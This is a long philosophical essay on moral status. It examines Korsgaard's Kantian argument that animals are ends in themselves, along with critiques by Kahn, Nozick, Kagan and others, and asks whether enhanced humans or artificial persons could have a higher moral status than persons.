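The idea that my good matters to me because it is mine can't justify including other people while leaving out animals. It would imply that a dog's good matters only to the dog, which can't draw any moral conclusion from this, but also that my neighbour's good matters only to my neighbour. Someone who wants to include people and leave out animals needs a feature that people have and animals don't, and reason is the obvious candidate. On the wide principle, what is good for a being matters if things can be good or bad for it. On the narrow principle, it matters only if the being is also rational. Your choice to take an aspirin fits both principles, because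 you can both feel pain and reason.

The garden example doesn't settle which principle you hold. It shows that you didn't choose the garden out of respect for a law you had already made. But you might still have thought the garden was worth having because it would be good for someone rational.

Korsgaard has two replies to this possibility. First, the argument doesn't require the narrow principle. Only rational beings have to presuppose that their good matters, but what they presuppose can apply to other beings too. Similarly, only people who can write can draw up a list of who needs feeding, but they can include people who can't write. Second, many of the things we pursue, such as food, sex, comfort, and freedom from pain and fear, are good for us as animals, not merely as rational beings.

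A defender of the narrow principle could answer the second reply by pointing out that it's hard to think clearly when you are hungry or have a toothache. An austere person might value food and comfort only because they keep her reason working, and see nothing good in pleasures that don't. Hardly anyone is like this, but Korsgaard's claim is about what every rational choice presupposes, so one consistent exception would refute it. The first reply is sound, but it shows only that we may accept the wide principle, not that we must. Korsgaard herself calls the wide reading "more natural".

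Korsgaard agrees that something can be good for someone without being good absolutely. She thinks we simply take our own good to be good absolutely when we choose, so step 3 isn't an ordinary inference. But this doesn't solve the problem, because if she's right, people who take this attitude only to the good of rational beings haven't made a mistake in logic. Kahn, who notes that several other critics have raised the problem, concludes that her argument lets us either treat sentient animals as ends in themselves or say that we value our animal nature only as the animal nature of a rational being.

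According to Kahn, in her 2004 lecture Korsgaard considers a case in which you are about to lose your reason and can decide beforehand whether someone will torture you afterwards. She thinks anyone who reflected on this and still said the torture wouldn't matter would be lying or deceiving themselves.

Kahn disagrees, partly because of how students respond to a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which someone is going to wipe your brain clean and then torture you. Williams expects you to say that you should be afraid, but only a small handful of Kahn's students say so. Kahn infers that people could be just as indifferent to torture that came after they lost their reason. But these students may think that the person being tortured would no longer be them. If so, they needn't fear the torture for themselves, but they could still think it terrible for whoever feels it.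 Their responses therefore don't answer Korsgaard's question, which is whether the torture would matter.

Kahn's other example is a bigger problem for Korsgaard. Many people care about what happens to their corpses, but we don't conclude that corpses are ends in themselves. You might care about your body after you had lost your reason in the same way, because it used to be the body of a rational being. But if the torturer used a general anaesthetic, it would remove most of what was bad about the torture for you, while it would make no difference to a corpse. So the concern in Korsgaard's example seems to be about pain, which a being can feel even if it lacks reason.

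The same is true in more ordinary cases, such as taking an aspirin for a headache. Your ability to assess reasons helps explain how you can decide to take the aspirin, but it doesn't seem to be part of what makes the headache bad. If the pain were so severe that you couldn't think, it would hardly matter any less. So the narrow principle adds a condition that doesn't help explain why we care about our own pain.

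This is probably the best case for step 5, though it doesn't prove that every rational being must value animals. It makes the narrow principle look arbitrary, but someone could still hold that principle consistently. They would have to say that a person's burn matters because the person can reason. They would also have to say that a newborn baby's burn doesn't matter in itself, unless they count her as rational because of her later life or her species.

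Schapiro (2022), in *Animal nature within and without*, raises a different doubt about Korsgaard's argument. Your animal nature isn't a separate creature with its own life to lead, as a dog's is. One could develop this into an objection to step 5. When you take an aspirin, you look after a rational being who has a body, and you may not be expressing any view about creatures that can't reason.

How serious Schapiro's doubt is depends on which version of the argument Korsgaard uses. Kahn distinguishes a weaker version, in which we value certain interests that we have as sentient beings, such as avoiding suffering, and so must value them wherever they occur. This version doesn't require us to have a separate animal self. In the stronger version, we value the self for whom things can be good or bad, which Korsgaard calls "your animal self", and Schapiro's doubt applies more directly. But the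 stronger version also counts more of animals' interests, because it includes whatever is good for the animal. A dog may care a great deal about sniffing lamp posts, for example, and the weaker version might give that interest no importance because few of us share it.

### Does all value come from reason?

Kahn also argues that Korsgaard's case for animals undermines the older argument it is built on. In a 1986 paper, Korsgaard read Kant as tracing the value of our ends back through a series of conditions to something unconditionally good. In Kahn's example, eating a piece of chocolate is good only if you want it, and satisfying that want is good only if it contributes to your happiness, as satisfying a gout sufferer's craving for red meat would not. Your happiness is good only if you deserve it by having a good will. The regress ends with the good will, which Korsgaard regards as the perfected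 form of the capacity for rational choice. But if rational choice is the condition of all other value, the value of a dog's comfort must depend on it too. Kahn concludes that the older argument leads directly to the narrow principle.

Kahn also points out that Korsgaard changed a premise. She used to hold that nothing is objectively good independently of rational beings, and in her later work she holds that nothing is objectively good independently of sentient beings. The two claims are compatible if they concern different things. The older one could be about judging that something is good absolutely, which requires reason, and the newer one about things being good or bad for someone, which in her sense requires feeling. But accepting the older premise doesn't commit a reader to the newer one, which makes the conclusion about animals much easier to reach.

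*Valuing Our Humanity*, a later work by Korsgaard, contains a reply to the charge that the two arguments conflict. Korsgaard says there that she no longer needs the general claim that the condition of all value must itself be valuable. To value people is to treat their interests or choices as important, so we show that we value ourselves by treating our own interests this way. Rational beings might then be the only ones who can confer value, but they could still confer it on other beings. Similarly, even if only presidents can grant pardons, they can pardon people who aren't presidents. This seems to remove the conflict, though Korsgaard can then no longer use the regress to show that reason has a value above everything else.

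In Korsgaard's theory, a dog's pain is bad for the dog whatever we think, but it is bad absolutely only because reflective beings commit themselves to treating it as bad. The objection that this makes the dog's protection depend on a fact about us has less force against Korsgaard than against Kant's indirect duties. Kant based the duty not to kick a dog on what kicking it does to our own moral character, whereas Korsgaard's reason not to kick it is that this is bad for the dog. Other people's claims on us also depend on our commitments in the same way in her theory. But it seems strange that, if no reflective beings had ever evolved, millions of years of animal suffering would have been bad for each animal and not bad in any further sense.

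### Who has a right to use the earth?

Korsgaard makes the same kind of argument about property, where Kant seems to leave even less room for animals. Kant thinks that having a legal right means being allowed to use force, or to have the state use it for you, and that only the protection of freedom can justify that force. You can't freely grow wheat in a field if I may plant beans there at any time, so you must be able to claim the field as yours. But you aren't my master, so you can't simply order me to keep off. Kant's solution is that human beings originally possess the land in common. Each of us has a right to be wherever nature or chance has placed us, and to live off what we find there. We can then divide the land under laws we make together.

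Korsgaard points out that nature and chance placed animals here too, and that they also have to use the earth to live. Only rational beings have to ask whether they have a right to do so, but, as before, this doesn't imply that only rational beings have the right. On her view, animals are among those to whom the earth belongs, not part of what we may divide up. She doesn't think we should protect them by giving them property, and she leaves most of the details open. But she suggests that we have some duties to preserve habitats, that domestic animals have a right not to starve, and that animals' bodies aren't ours to use as we please.

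Someone who accepts the narrow principle can reply that we need to presuppose only that rational beings may use the earth. But Korsgaard also has an argument that doesn't need step 5. She traces the idea that humanity holds the world in common to the book of Genesis, and thinks Kant simply assumed that animals are a kind of thing people can own. If we give up the idea of common possession, nobody gave us the animals, and we have power over them but no right to them. This doesn't prove that a pig is an end in itself, but it does mean that a farmer who claims to own one has to say what entitles him to it. He can't just say that he is stronger than the pig, since Kant wouldn't accept that answer between persons.

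## If animals are ends in themselves, do they count as much as humans?

Someone can accept that a pig is an end in itself and still think that a person counts for more when their interests conflict. Suppose researchers could learn to cure a painful human disease by giving it to pigs. Korsgaard thinks that nobody can rank the people above the pigs and that the experiment is wrong. Nozick describes a view that would allow it if the people gained more than the pigs lost. Kagan thinks pigs have the same kinds of claims as people, but weaker ones.

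### More important to whom?

Korsgaard calls goodness and importance "tethered", meaning that whatever is good is good for someone and whatever is important is important to someone. So when people say that humans are more important than rabbits, she asks to whom. Your life and a rabbit's life are each more important to the one living it than to the other. No point of view beyond those of individual creatures could settle the matter. In Prospect's *The philosophical necessity of animal rights* (2018), she says this doesn't exactly make people and animals equal. She thinks we have no common standard for comparing them.

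Korsgaard questions whether we can say that your life matters more to you than a rabbit's life matters to the rabbit, even though you have plans and the rabbit probably doesn't. In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books' 2019 review of *Fellow Creatures*, she argues that the rabbit's life contains everything that can ever be good or bad for the rabbit, except perhaps the lives of her offspring. The rabbit loses all of it when she dies, so "there is something imponderable about these comparisons". In *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing*, Korsgaard grants that it is somewhat plausible that death is worse for humans, partly because we may need to complete our plans to make sense of earlier sacrifices.

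Tethering doesn't rule out every comparison between species. A pinprick is surely less bad for me than a broken leg is for a dog, and Korsgaard herself mentions that pain may often be worse for animals, who can't know when it will end or whether it will do them good. Her claim is more plausible if we take it to be about creatures rather than harms, because suffering a worse harm doesn't make a creature more important.

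Korsgaard also denies that humans are superior to animals. People usually say that we are superior because we have a moral nature and animals don't. She answers that we can't rank animals lower by a standard that doesn't apply to them, as we would if we called a fox wicked for killing hens.

She also doesn't think that human lives are better. What is good for a creature depends on its nature, so a dog without music or science isn't missing anything. John Stuart Mill thought that people who know both higher and lower pleasures prefer the higher ones, but nobody has lived both a human life and a dog's. A life with more kinds of good in it might still be better, even if the dog has no reason to envy it. But this wouldn't show that humans count for more, since we don't think one person is more valuable than another because more good things happen in their life.

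### Can one creature's gain make up for another's loss?

Korsgaard also uses tethering to argue against adding up goods across creatures. In Erich's *Interview with Christine M. Korsgaard*, she imagines that Jack would enjoy Jill's convertible more than Jill does. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total of pleasure, should apparently take the car from Jill and give it to Jack. Korsgaard thinks this would be better for Jack and worse for Jill, "and that's all", because there is no third party for whom it would be better on the whole.

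Korsgaard's *On the Value of People and Animals* supports this with an argument about compensation. If I go to the dentist today to avoid worse pain next month, I am compensated for my discomfort. If someone hurts me to spare you worse pain, I get nothing in return, and you made no sacrifice that needed compensation.

On this view, we may not sacrifice an animal's good just because doing so would benefit someone else. This rules out painful, invasive or fatal experiments, and Korsgaard says it would even if pain always mattered less to animals than to us. We may keep animals as pets or make them work only if this is compatible with their own good. She also doubts that anyone could do the calculation needed to justify the experiments. People have dissected animals since Roman times, and it's unclear whether the harm weighed against a modern cure should include the harm to animals from which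 we learned basic anatomy, or to all those from which we learned nothing.

Korsgaard's conclusion about experiments may be right, but her argument against adding doesn't seem to establish it. If five horses die in a burning barn, each death is bad for the horse that dies. It's hard to see why the total must also be bad for some sixth sufferer before we can say that five deaths are worse than one. Someone who can open only one of two doors, with one horse behind the first and five behind the second, seems to have a good reason to open the second. One can believe this and still agree with her that we mustn't kill a healthy horse to save five others.

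Choosing between creatures is also difficult when nobody is using anyone. The New York Review of Books points out that what is good for the lion is bad for the antelope, and that recognising both as ends in themselves doesn't resolve the conflict. This is especially hard for Korsgaard's theory, which holds that what is good for someone is good absolutely only if it is compatible with the good of others. When two creatures' interests conflict, neither creature's good seems to meet this condition.

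Korsgaard accepts that nature doesn't fit our moral standards, and that we can't treat all animals as those standards require. She also considers whether solidarity might allow us to put our own species first in a life-or-death emergency, such as when rats are spreading plague. This wouldn't imply that people are more important than rats, just as saving your own child first doesn't imply that other children matter less. But a patient dying of cancer could call that an emergency too, and ask why we may kill rats that carry plague but not rats that might help to find a cure. Solidarity alone wouldn't explain the difference, and the best Kantian answer is probably that we kill the plague rats to stop a threat, while we would use the laboratory rats as a means.

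### Kantianism for people, utilitarianism for animals

Nozick asks the Kantian whether there could be anything "morally intermediate between persons and stones". If we took away some features of a person, we would expect to get a being that others may sometimes sacrifice but may not treat as a mere object. Animals seem to be such beings. The resulting view, which he sums up as "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", allows us to harm an animal only if other animals or people gain more than the animal loses, and forbids us to sacrifice a person for anyone's benefit. Nozick calls this view "too minimal" and doesn't endorse it.

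On this view, an animal's pain counts in full, as much as equal pain in a person would for an ordinary utilitarian, so the view restricts how people may treat animals more than it may seem to. Nozick imagines that you enjoy swinging a baseball bat, but in the only place you can swing it, you would smash the skull of a cow standing there. You could touch your toes instead, though it would be less fun. He can't find a principle that would forbid the swing and still allow us to kill animals for the extra pleasure of eating them, and he concludes that Americans shouldn't eat meat. But the view would still let us make an animal bear almost anything if a person would gain more than the animal would lose.

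On this view, nobody could make a person bear anything for an animal's sake, and Nozick doubts that this is right. He asks whether we couldn't save 10,000 animals from excruciating suffering by causing slight discomfort to one person who had nothing to do with their suffering. Most of us would say we could. He even wonders whether the view would allow us to punish people for cruelty to animals, since punishment imposes something on a person for an animal's sake. He suggests that if the protection of persons can give way to spare other people agony, perhaps it can also give way for animals, though less readily.

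Nozick also worries that utilitarianism about animals protects them too little. If humans always gained far more from sacrificing an animal than the animal lost, the view would let us sacrifice almost all of them. It may also allow us to kill an animal painlessly if we replace it with one that is equally happy. He concludes that "even for animals, utilitarianism won't do as the whole story", but he doesn't offer an alternative.

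Some of these problems depend on how utilitarian the view is. Nozick intends it only to forbid harms that don't produce a greater benefit. A stronger version would also require us to produce the greatest total happiness, so you might have to give up your career to look after injured birds. *‘Utilitarianism for animals: deontology for people’*, an article on the difference between doing harm and allowing it, rejects the stronger version. It argues that taking persons seriously means recognising them as agents with lives to lead, not only as potential victims, so they needn't always do what is best overall.

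Medical research still poses a challenge for Nozick's weaker version. In *A Test of ‘Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People’*, Wendler (2021) works out which welfare trade-offs the slogan would permit in animal experiments and asks whether they are acceptable. Wendler concludes that the slogan is mistaken because at least some constraints on sacrificing individuals must also protect sentient animals.

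The earlier example of testing a better rash cream on 200 dogs shows how such an exchange could go wrong. Suppose the test would cause each dog 10,000 units of pain, and the cream would spare ten million people one unit each. The dogs lose 2 million units and the people gain 10 million, so the slogan permits the test. Yet each dog would suffer 10,000 times as much as any person would be spared. Many people who accept some animal research would probably refuse this test for the dogs' sake.

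Korsgaard thinks a person's pain matters because the person matters, whereas utilitarians think the pain itself matters and the creature is only where it occurs. She calls it "simply inconsistent" to apply the first view to people and the second to animals. Anyone who does so needs a reason for treating the two differently. A defender could say that people's ability to run their own lives gives them extra protection, which isn't a contradiction. But this explains only why people have more protection than dogs, not why dogs should have none against being sacrificed.

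### What people say about sacrificing pigs

Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, use ten studies with 4,662 participants to dispute what philosophers often assume, that Nozick's slogan captures common sense. In one study, 918 people imagined a virus that would kill 100 individuals unless researchers infected and killed 10 healthy members of the same species to find a vaccine. They rated the sacrifice from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right). The average was 2.85 when the victims and beneficiaries were humans and 4.85 when they were pigs. When asked how many the sacrifice would have to save, 65% said that no number could justify killing the 10 humans, and 25% said the same about the 10 pigs.

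Kahane and Caviola infer that most people accept constraints on harming animals but treat them as much weaker than those on harming humans. This reading is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. An average of 4.85 is on the "right" side of the scale, and it may combine answers from people who reject all such sacrifices with answers from people who simply count lives. In another of their studies, destroying 10 paintings or chairs to save 100 averaged only 5.83. Hardly anyone thinks chairs have rights, so part of the reluctance to sacrifice animals may be a general dislike of destroying things.

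### Weaker rights for simpler minds

Kagan defends a similar view in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*. He starts from the idea behind the Singer Problem, that a being with more of the features that ground moral standing should count for more unless something prevents this. So people count for more than pigs, and pigs for more than fish. This difference affects both how much a pain counts and the rights that protect against it. He contrasts this with "unitarianism", on which equal pains count equally, whoever feels them.

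A right is stronger the more good it takes to outweigh it. Suppose a pig's status is 0.4 of a person's, and a benefit must be 10 times as great as the harm to outweigh a pig's right and 1,000 times as great to outweigh a person's. Kagan gives no such figures, but they help to compare the views. The table shows how large a benefit would justify causing 100 units of pain.

| View | Benefit to people that would justify hurting a pig | Benefit to pigs that would justify hurting a person |
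|---|---|---|
| Korsgaard | None | None |
| Nozick's slogan | More than 100 | None |
| Hierarchy without rights | More than 40 | More than 250 |
| Hierarchy with rights | More than 400 | More than 250,000 |

The pig's lower status makes its pain count for only 40, but its right multiplies this to 400. So a hierarchy can protect a pig better or worse than Nozick's slogan does, depending on how strong the right is. It can also explain why one person should put up with slight discomfort to spare 10,000 animals agony, because the benefit to the animals is enormous. But a large enough gain for a person could still justify making the pig suffer.

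Kagan doesn't think this excuses what we do now, and calls our treatment of animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions". But he admits that he hasn't worked out the theory that would show exactly which practices are wrong. Without some idea of the real figures, it's hard to use the hierarchy to decide whether a particular experiment should go ahead.

A continuous scale would rank Ben above Ann, so Kagan proposes about half a dozen levels instead. He argues that we should judge moral rules by how well they would work for people with our limited knowledge and motivation, and that we would make too many mistakes with a finer scale. As a rough illustration, he puts great apes, dolphins and squid just below persons, followed by dogs and pigs, then rabbits and cows, then fish and reptiles, and finally insects. We would normally go by species but make exceptions in obvious cases. For example,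 if a vitamin turned a golden retriever into a person who wrote poetry, the dog would have the same status as we do.

Kagan also accepts that some humans with severe impairments have a lower status than other people, though perhaps only in the most extreme and unmistakable cases. He places them above animals with similar minds because they could have been persons, a feature he calls "modal personhood". Few defenders of human equality will think this raises these humans' status enough.

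The survey supports his hierarchy less than it may seem to. Among the animals, people were most reluctant to sacrifice pandas, and they were slightly more reluctant to sacrifice squirrels than chimpanzees, so they weren't responding mainly to psychological capacity.

*All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020) rejects two of Kagan's premises, that moral standing rests on agency and that unitarianism would demand too much of us. The premise about agency matters most for pain. A being with long-term plans may well lose more by dying, and a unitarian can count that greater loss. But if the ability to reason doesn't contribute to a headache's badness, it's unclear why that ability should make a person's headache count for more than a pig's equally bad one. Kagan seems wrong to place the burden of proof on those who deny that it does.

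Kagan's explanation of human equality is also less secure than it looks. Unlike Carter, he puts Ann and Ben on one level because we are bad at grading people. He expects that all normal adults would still share a level even if there were two or three times as many levels. He may be right, but on his explanation their equality still depends partly on how well we can tell them apart.

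## Could some beings have a higher moral status than persons?

Even if persons have a higher moral status than animals, some beings might have a higher status than persons. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asks whether beings from another galaxy could stand to us as most people think we stand to animals and, if so, whether they would be justified in using us whenever the total benefit was large enough. Kant would say no, because he thought a human being could claim equality with every other rational being. But some of the reasons people give for ranking persons above animals might also be reasons for ranking other beings above persons.

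### Nozick's three statuses

Nozick imagines a scale of three moral statuses. Nobody may sacrifice a being with status 1 for any other being. We may sacrifice a being with status 2, but only for beings higher on the scale. We may sacrifice a being with status 3 for beings at its own level or higher. People usually assume that animals have status 3 and humans have status 1. Nozick asks who would then have status 2, and suggests, "Perhaps we occupy status 2!" In that case I may not kill you to save five other people, but I might be allowed to kill you for the sake of a higher being. He notes that some theological views include something like this, since they allow God to sacrifice people for his own purposes.

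We can't determine which status we have from our judgements about real cases. Nobody has met a higher being, so "never sacrifice a person" and "never sacrifice a person except for a higher being" have the same implications in every case that anyone has faced. They differ only in imaginary cases, which didn't shape our moral views.

We can still compare how the two theories explain our judgements. A Kantian says a surgeon mustn't kill a patient for her organs because the patient has her own life to run and isn't there for others to use. This explanation doesn't mention the rank of the people who need the organs. A defender of status 2 could reply that we leave rank out because everyone we have met has the same one, much as people seldom mention oxygen when they explain a house fire. But we have independent evidence that fires need oxygen, and none that the patient's protection depends on rank.

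Nozick also imagines visitors from another planet who, as children, go through every stage of moral development that psychologists have found in humans. They say they then go through fourteen more. They can't explain the later stages to us, but they say their adults can see that it is permissible to sacrifice us for their well-being, or at least to preserve their higher capacities. It's hard to dismiss them, because we know that we make moral mistakes and they seem to understand morality better than we do. But a later stage isn't always an improvement, since, as Nozick points out, people also have to pass through earlier stages of life before they become senile.

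If the visitors were right, you too might be allowed to sacrifice your neighbour for a higher being's benefit. Whether you are depends on which feature of your neighbour protects him. Nozick doubts that intelligence could be enough, and asks whether more intelligent beings would then be free to ignore limits in dealing with us. He conjectures that the important feature is the ability to shape one's life according to an overall plan, and so to give it meaning. But he suggests only that this might support "at least" status 2 for humans.

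### Having more of the same capacity

Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, describes three ways a being might have a higher moral status than we do. It could have much more of a capacity that already matters, such as reason or the ability to feel pleasure. It could have a new capacity that we can't conceive of. Or it could be so unlike us that we couldn't count it as one individual.

Schwitzgebel thinks that equality among humans weakens the argument that a being could have higher moral status by having more of some capacity. We don't give extra moral weight to people who feel joy and sorrow more strongly, or who are more rational or creative. If humans are equal because each of us has enough of the relevant capacity, a being with a thousand times as much also has enough, so it would be our equal.

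Allen Buchanan gives a similar argument about enhanced humans. He thinks persons are beings who can hold each other accountable, and that becoming much better at this wouldn't make someone more than a person. McMahan reports Buchanan's observation that people already differ considerably in the capacities that make them persons, and that this doesn't tempt us to rank them. Buchanan grants that being unable to imagine a higher threshold doesn't make the idea contradictory, but he thinks anyone who believes in one should be able to give some account of what it would be like.

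All humans could have equal moral status even if there were a higher threshold above them. Agar, following Thomas Douglas, distinguishes strong thresholds from weak ones. No improvement in the relevant capacity affects status above a strong threshold, whereas very large improvements might do so above a weak one, though moderate ones don't. A language school may put everyone with a fair knowledge of Spanish in the intermediate class, whether they barely passed the beginners' test or narrowly missed the advanced class. Similarly, all humans might share one status while a superior reasoner had a higher one. Timmer likewise argues that, for range properties, equal status within one range doesn't rule out a higher range.

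Agar's comparison answers the argument that a threshold, by its nature, can have nothing above it, but it gives us no reason to believe in a higher threshold. The school has an advanced class because advanced students need different lessons. We would need a similar reason to give a much better reasoner stronger protection against being killed or used, and the comparison doesn't supply one.

In reply to Buchanan, the philosopher David DeGrazia tries to describe such beings. He imagines that by 2145 genetic enhancement has produced people who are reliably impartial when they ought to be. They make correct moral judgements under pressure and regard weakness of will as a psychological disorder. They see us as "haphazard" moral agents. Buchanan could naturally answer that we can still be accountable, while dogs can't. DeGrazia replies that accountability also comes in degrees. We can expect a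 well-trained dog to come when called and not to bite friends of the family, so it is slightly accountable. If a dog's much weaker accountability justifies giving it a lower status than ours, the enhanced people could use the same argument to give us a lower status than theirs.

The comparison with the dog isn't very convincing. A dog responds to training, but unlike an unreliable person, it can't understand a complaint, consider whether it is fair and apologise. If someone often breaks promises because he is weak-willed, we may stop relying on him, but we don't conclude that sacrificing his life has become easier to justify. DeGrazia's example of small children, who become accountable gradually, is more convincing. But it mostly shows that the lower threshold is hard to locate, not that there is another one far above it.

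DeGrazia thinks the enhanced people would have about as much justification for claiming a higher status than us as we have for claiming a higher status than animals. But he doesn't conclude that they outrank us. He is tentatively inclined to give up levels of status and base moral standing on sentience. On that view, we could still treat beings differently when their interests differ.

Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, argues that anyone who bases moral status on respect for persons must accept that "post-persons", or radically enhanced people, would have a higher moral status than persons. Terrill argues that denying them this status would fail to respect their greater capacities, much as treating a brilliant mathematician as if she couldn't do basic arithmetic would be disrespectful.

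The argument seems to move from admiration to respect, but we can admire the mathematician more than her students without thinking that she has a stronger right to life. Terrill also defines post-persons as having a higher status than ours, which makes it trivially true that any post-persons outrank us. Terrill anticipates this objection and replies that respect-based views support the ranking on principle. But Buchanan could accept that beings with all the abilities Terrill describes may exist and still deny that any of them are post-persons in Terrill's sense.

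### Having a capacity that we lack

McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about merely increasing the capacities we have. He argues that our higher status comes from capacities that differ in kind from those of animals, even though they developed from lesser abilities. Further enhancement might similarly give the supra-persons he imagines new capacities.

Schwitzgebel compares us to sea turtles, which could never understand cryptocurrency. A turtle can feel pleasure and pain but can't consider moral rules, while we can do both. Some other being might have those two capacities and a third that gives it a higher moral standing than ours. People who think moral standing has one basis can deny that the third capacity would matter. But those who think it has several bases have no clear reason to believe that humans have them all.

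It's difficult to say what the extra capacity could be. Agar thinks we should expect this, because the difference would lie in a way of reasoning. Someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, can work through the main steps of the proof. Similarly, anyone who properly understood a higher form of practical reasoning could already use it, if only slowly and with mistakes, and would therefore belong to the higher group. So only those who have the capacity could describe it properly.

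This explains how a higher status could exist without our being able to describe its basis, but it proves less than Agar thinks. We can often describe an ability that we don't have. A colour-blind person can know that other people distinguish ripe tomatoes from green ones by sight, and can see why this is useful. McMahan even suggests that supra-persons might have a kind of free will that we lack, or might literally experience someone else's feelings while reflecting on those feelings from their own point of view.

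Neither example clearly justifies a higher status. Many people have thought that free will raises us above animals, and McMahan imagines that they were right about its importance but wrong that we have it. Elsewhere, though, he doubts that discovering we lacked this freedom would make us less worthy of respect. If we don't need it to have our present status, it isn't obvious why having it should raise someone else's. And for Kant, beings with moral freedom would be the only persons and we would be things, so they wouldn't have a higher status than persons.

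The ability to share other people's feelings would certainly make someone a better friend or judge, but it seems to affect how well they could treat others, not how well others should treat them. McMahan admits that his speculations prove nothing, but he thinks it is "too congenial to be true" that the highest threshold should lie just low enough to include every human after birth but still exclude every animal. That convenience is a good reason to distrust our own opinion, and it would be a reason to distrust the supra-persons' opinion too if they decided that the highest threshold lay just above us.

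### Do three levels suggest a fourth?

Agar argues mainly by induction. Rocks have no moral standing, sentient animals such as sheep have some, and persons have more. Practical reason can improve without limit, as mathematical knowledge can. It would be surprising if the small range of minds we know contained three levels and the vast range above us contained no more. Agar contrasts this with the search for intelligent life on other planets, where we have to generalise from one example rather than three.

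The comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is. We know that there is intelligent life on Earth, but it is disputed whether persons outrank sheep, and someone who gives equal weight to equal interests would count only two levels. Rocks are also an odd first level, since they don't matter in their own right.

Even if we accept all three levels, we need to know what produced them before we can predict a fourth. Young people may gain new legal rights at sixteen, eighteen and twenty-one. If we began to live for a thousand years, that alone wouldn't lead us to expect more new rights at 500. On the usual view, sheep rank above rocks because they can feel, and persons rank above sheep because they can reason. This pattern gives some support to the idea that a new kind of capacity could bring a new status, but not that better reasoning would.

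Agar also argues that we should defer to beings who understand morality better than we do, provided they are sincere. Agar finds it absurd that 0.99 recurring equals 1 but believes it because better mathematicians do. Perhaps we should accept the superior beings' view of our status in the same way. But deference supports the existence of a higher status only if those beings would believe it exists, and Agar relies on the induction to support that claim.

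We also have unusually good reason to defer to mathematicians, because they can usually break a proof into steps that others can check, and they seldom gain from one answer over another. The superior beings, by contrast, would gain a great deal from being allowed to use us, so they could be sincere and still biased, as people may be about animals.

### Beings that we can't count one by one

Schwitzgebel finds it attractive to give each person one point in moral decisions, but this assumes we can count persons. Artificial persons, if they ever exist, might copy themselves, merge or overlap. Schwitzgebel imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that can split into 100 copies and later rejoin. We might count it as one person, as 100 or as some number in between, and perhaps no answer would be correct for every purpose. A huge entity might also have the combined abilities of several humans without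 being either a single mind or a definite number of separate ones.

Suppose food is short and everyone gets one ration. If the monster splits into 100 copies just before the rations arrive and merges straight afterwards, it shouldn't get 100 rations. But if the copies live apart for years, form their own friendships and get hungry separately, refusing food to 99 of them looks unjust. So we might have to count the monster once for some purposes and many times for others, which Schwitzgebel says could amount to a partly superhuman standing.

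Someone who counts as 100 persons doesn't have a higher status in Nozick's sense. A village of 100 people isn't a higher kind of being than a hermit, and its size doesn't entitle it to use him merely as a means. But the villagers would outvote him, and they might get most of the medicine in an emergency. So someone who counts as 100 persons could gain a larger share of everything without weakening the Kantian rule against using people.

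### Would we lose any protection?

If there were beings above us, they might simply have more protection than we do, or we might have less than we have now. McMahan discusses both possibilities. He doesn't think that anyone is strictly inviolable, because an absolute rule attaches too much importance to small differences. If torture were absolutely forbidden, preventing a catastrophe could not justify even the mildest torture, though it could justify something only slightly milder that didn't count as torture. He concludes that killing one innocent person can be permissible if it is the only way to save enough others from wrongful killing, and supposes for the sake of argument that "enough" means about 1,000.

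He then suggests that saving 950 or 900 supra-persons might justify killing one of us, while it might take saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people to justify killing one supra-person. The table compares this suggestion with other possibilities by showing how many lives an act would have to save. The last two rows assume that the higher beings have Nozick's status 1 and that each of their lives is worth more than one of ours.

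| Arrangement | Killing a human to save humans | Killing a human to save higher beings | Killing a higher being to save humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No status above persons | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| More protection for higher beings, no less for us | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| McMahan's suggestion | 1,000 | 900 | 2,000 |
| Humans have status 2 | Never | 1 | Never |
| Humans have status 3 | 2 | 1 | Never |

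In the second row, humans keep all the protection they had, but they could still be worse off, because when somebody has to die, extra protection for one group makes the other group more likely to be chosen. In the third row, it also becomes slightly easier to justify sacrificing humans. But McMahan assumes that supra-persons would live longer and have a greater capacity for well-being, so each of them would lose more by dying. Someone who believes that all persons have equal status could accept his figures for that reason. To find out whether we believe in a higher status, we would have to compare a human and a supra-person who would lose equally much by dying.

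Agar expects something closer to the fourth row. People may sacrifice a few persons to prevent a disaster, such as a nuclear meltdown that would destroy a town, but not merely to produce a large benefit, such as a medical breakthrough. This could be because persons can reason or because they have the highest status of anyone involved, and only the second reason would stop being true if higher beings existed. Agar prefers the second explanation because we already use beings of lower status to benefit those of higher status, as when we feed carrots to rabbits or experiment on rhesus monkeys to cure human diseases. Enhanced people might have diseases of their own, and ordinary humans would make excellent test subjects because we would be their closest relatives. Kant's conclusions would still apply among ordinary humans, but not between us and enhanced people.

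The carrots are weak evidence, since nobody thinks we owe anything to a carrot. The monkeys are better evidence only if the experiments are permissible, which Korsgaard denies and many others doubt. Agar's explanation also makes my protection depend on who else is present. On this explanation, a doctor could not infect me to test a drug for other humans but could if the drug were for a higher being, even though I would be the same person and the infection would be just as bad for me. If I may refuse because my life is my own, as the Kantian says, I still have that reason to refuse when a better reasoner arrives.

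Terrill's view might put us in the last row. If full moral status is by definition the highest there is, and post-persons have a higher status than we do, then our own status becomes partial. Terrill concludes that our cognitive capacities are rudimentary compared with theirs. But the move from full to partial status could be just a change of label, since our abilities would stay the same. Ann can make and keep a promise whether or not somebody else can do it better, so the arrival of post-persons takes nothing from her unless her protection came from being at the top rather than from this ability.

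Terrill thinks we should prepare for this possibility by strengthening the protection we give to all sentient beings now, because we may one day need it ourselves. This is sensible, but one principle that Terrill recommends, from the philosopher Mary Anne Warren, still permits killing or hurting sentient beings when beings of higher status have no other feasible way to achieve their goals. That principle might give us as little protection as laboratory monkeys have today.

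Schwitzgebel's other two suggestions seem to add more to the claims of higher beings than they take away from ours. A new capacity might give its owner a new claim, but it wouldn't remove the capacities on which our claims rest. Our ability to reason doesn't make a pig's pain matter less, though people may use it as an excuse to ignore that pain. If an artificial person counts as 100 people, we may get smaller shares, but it would still be wrong for it to treat any of us merely as a means.

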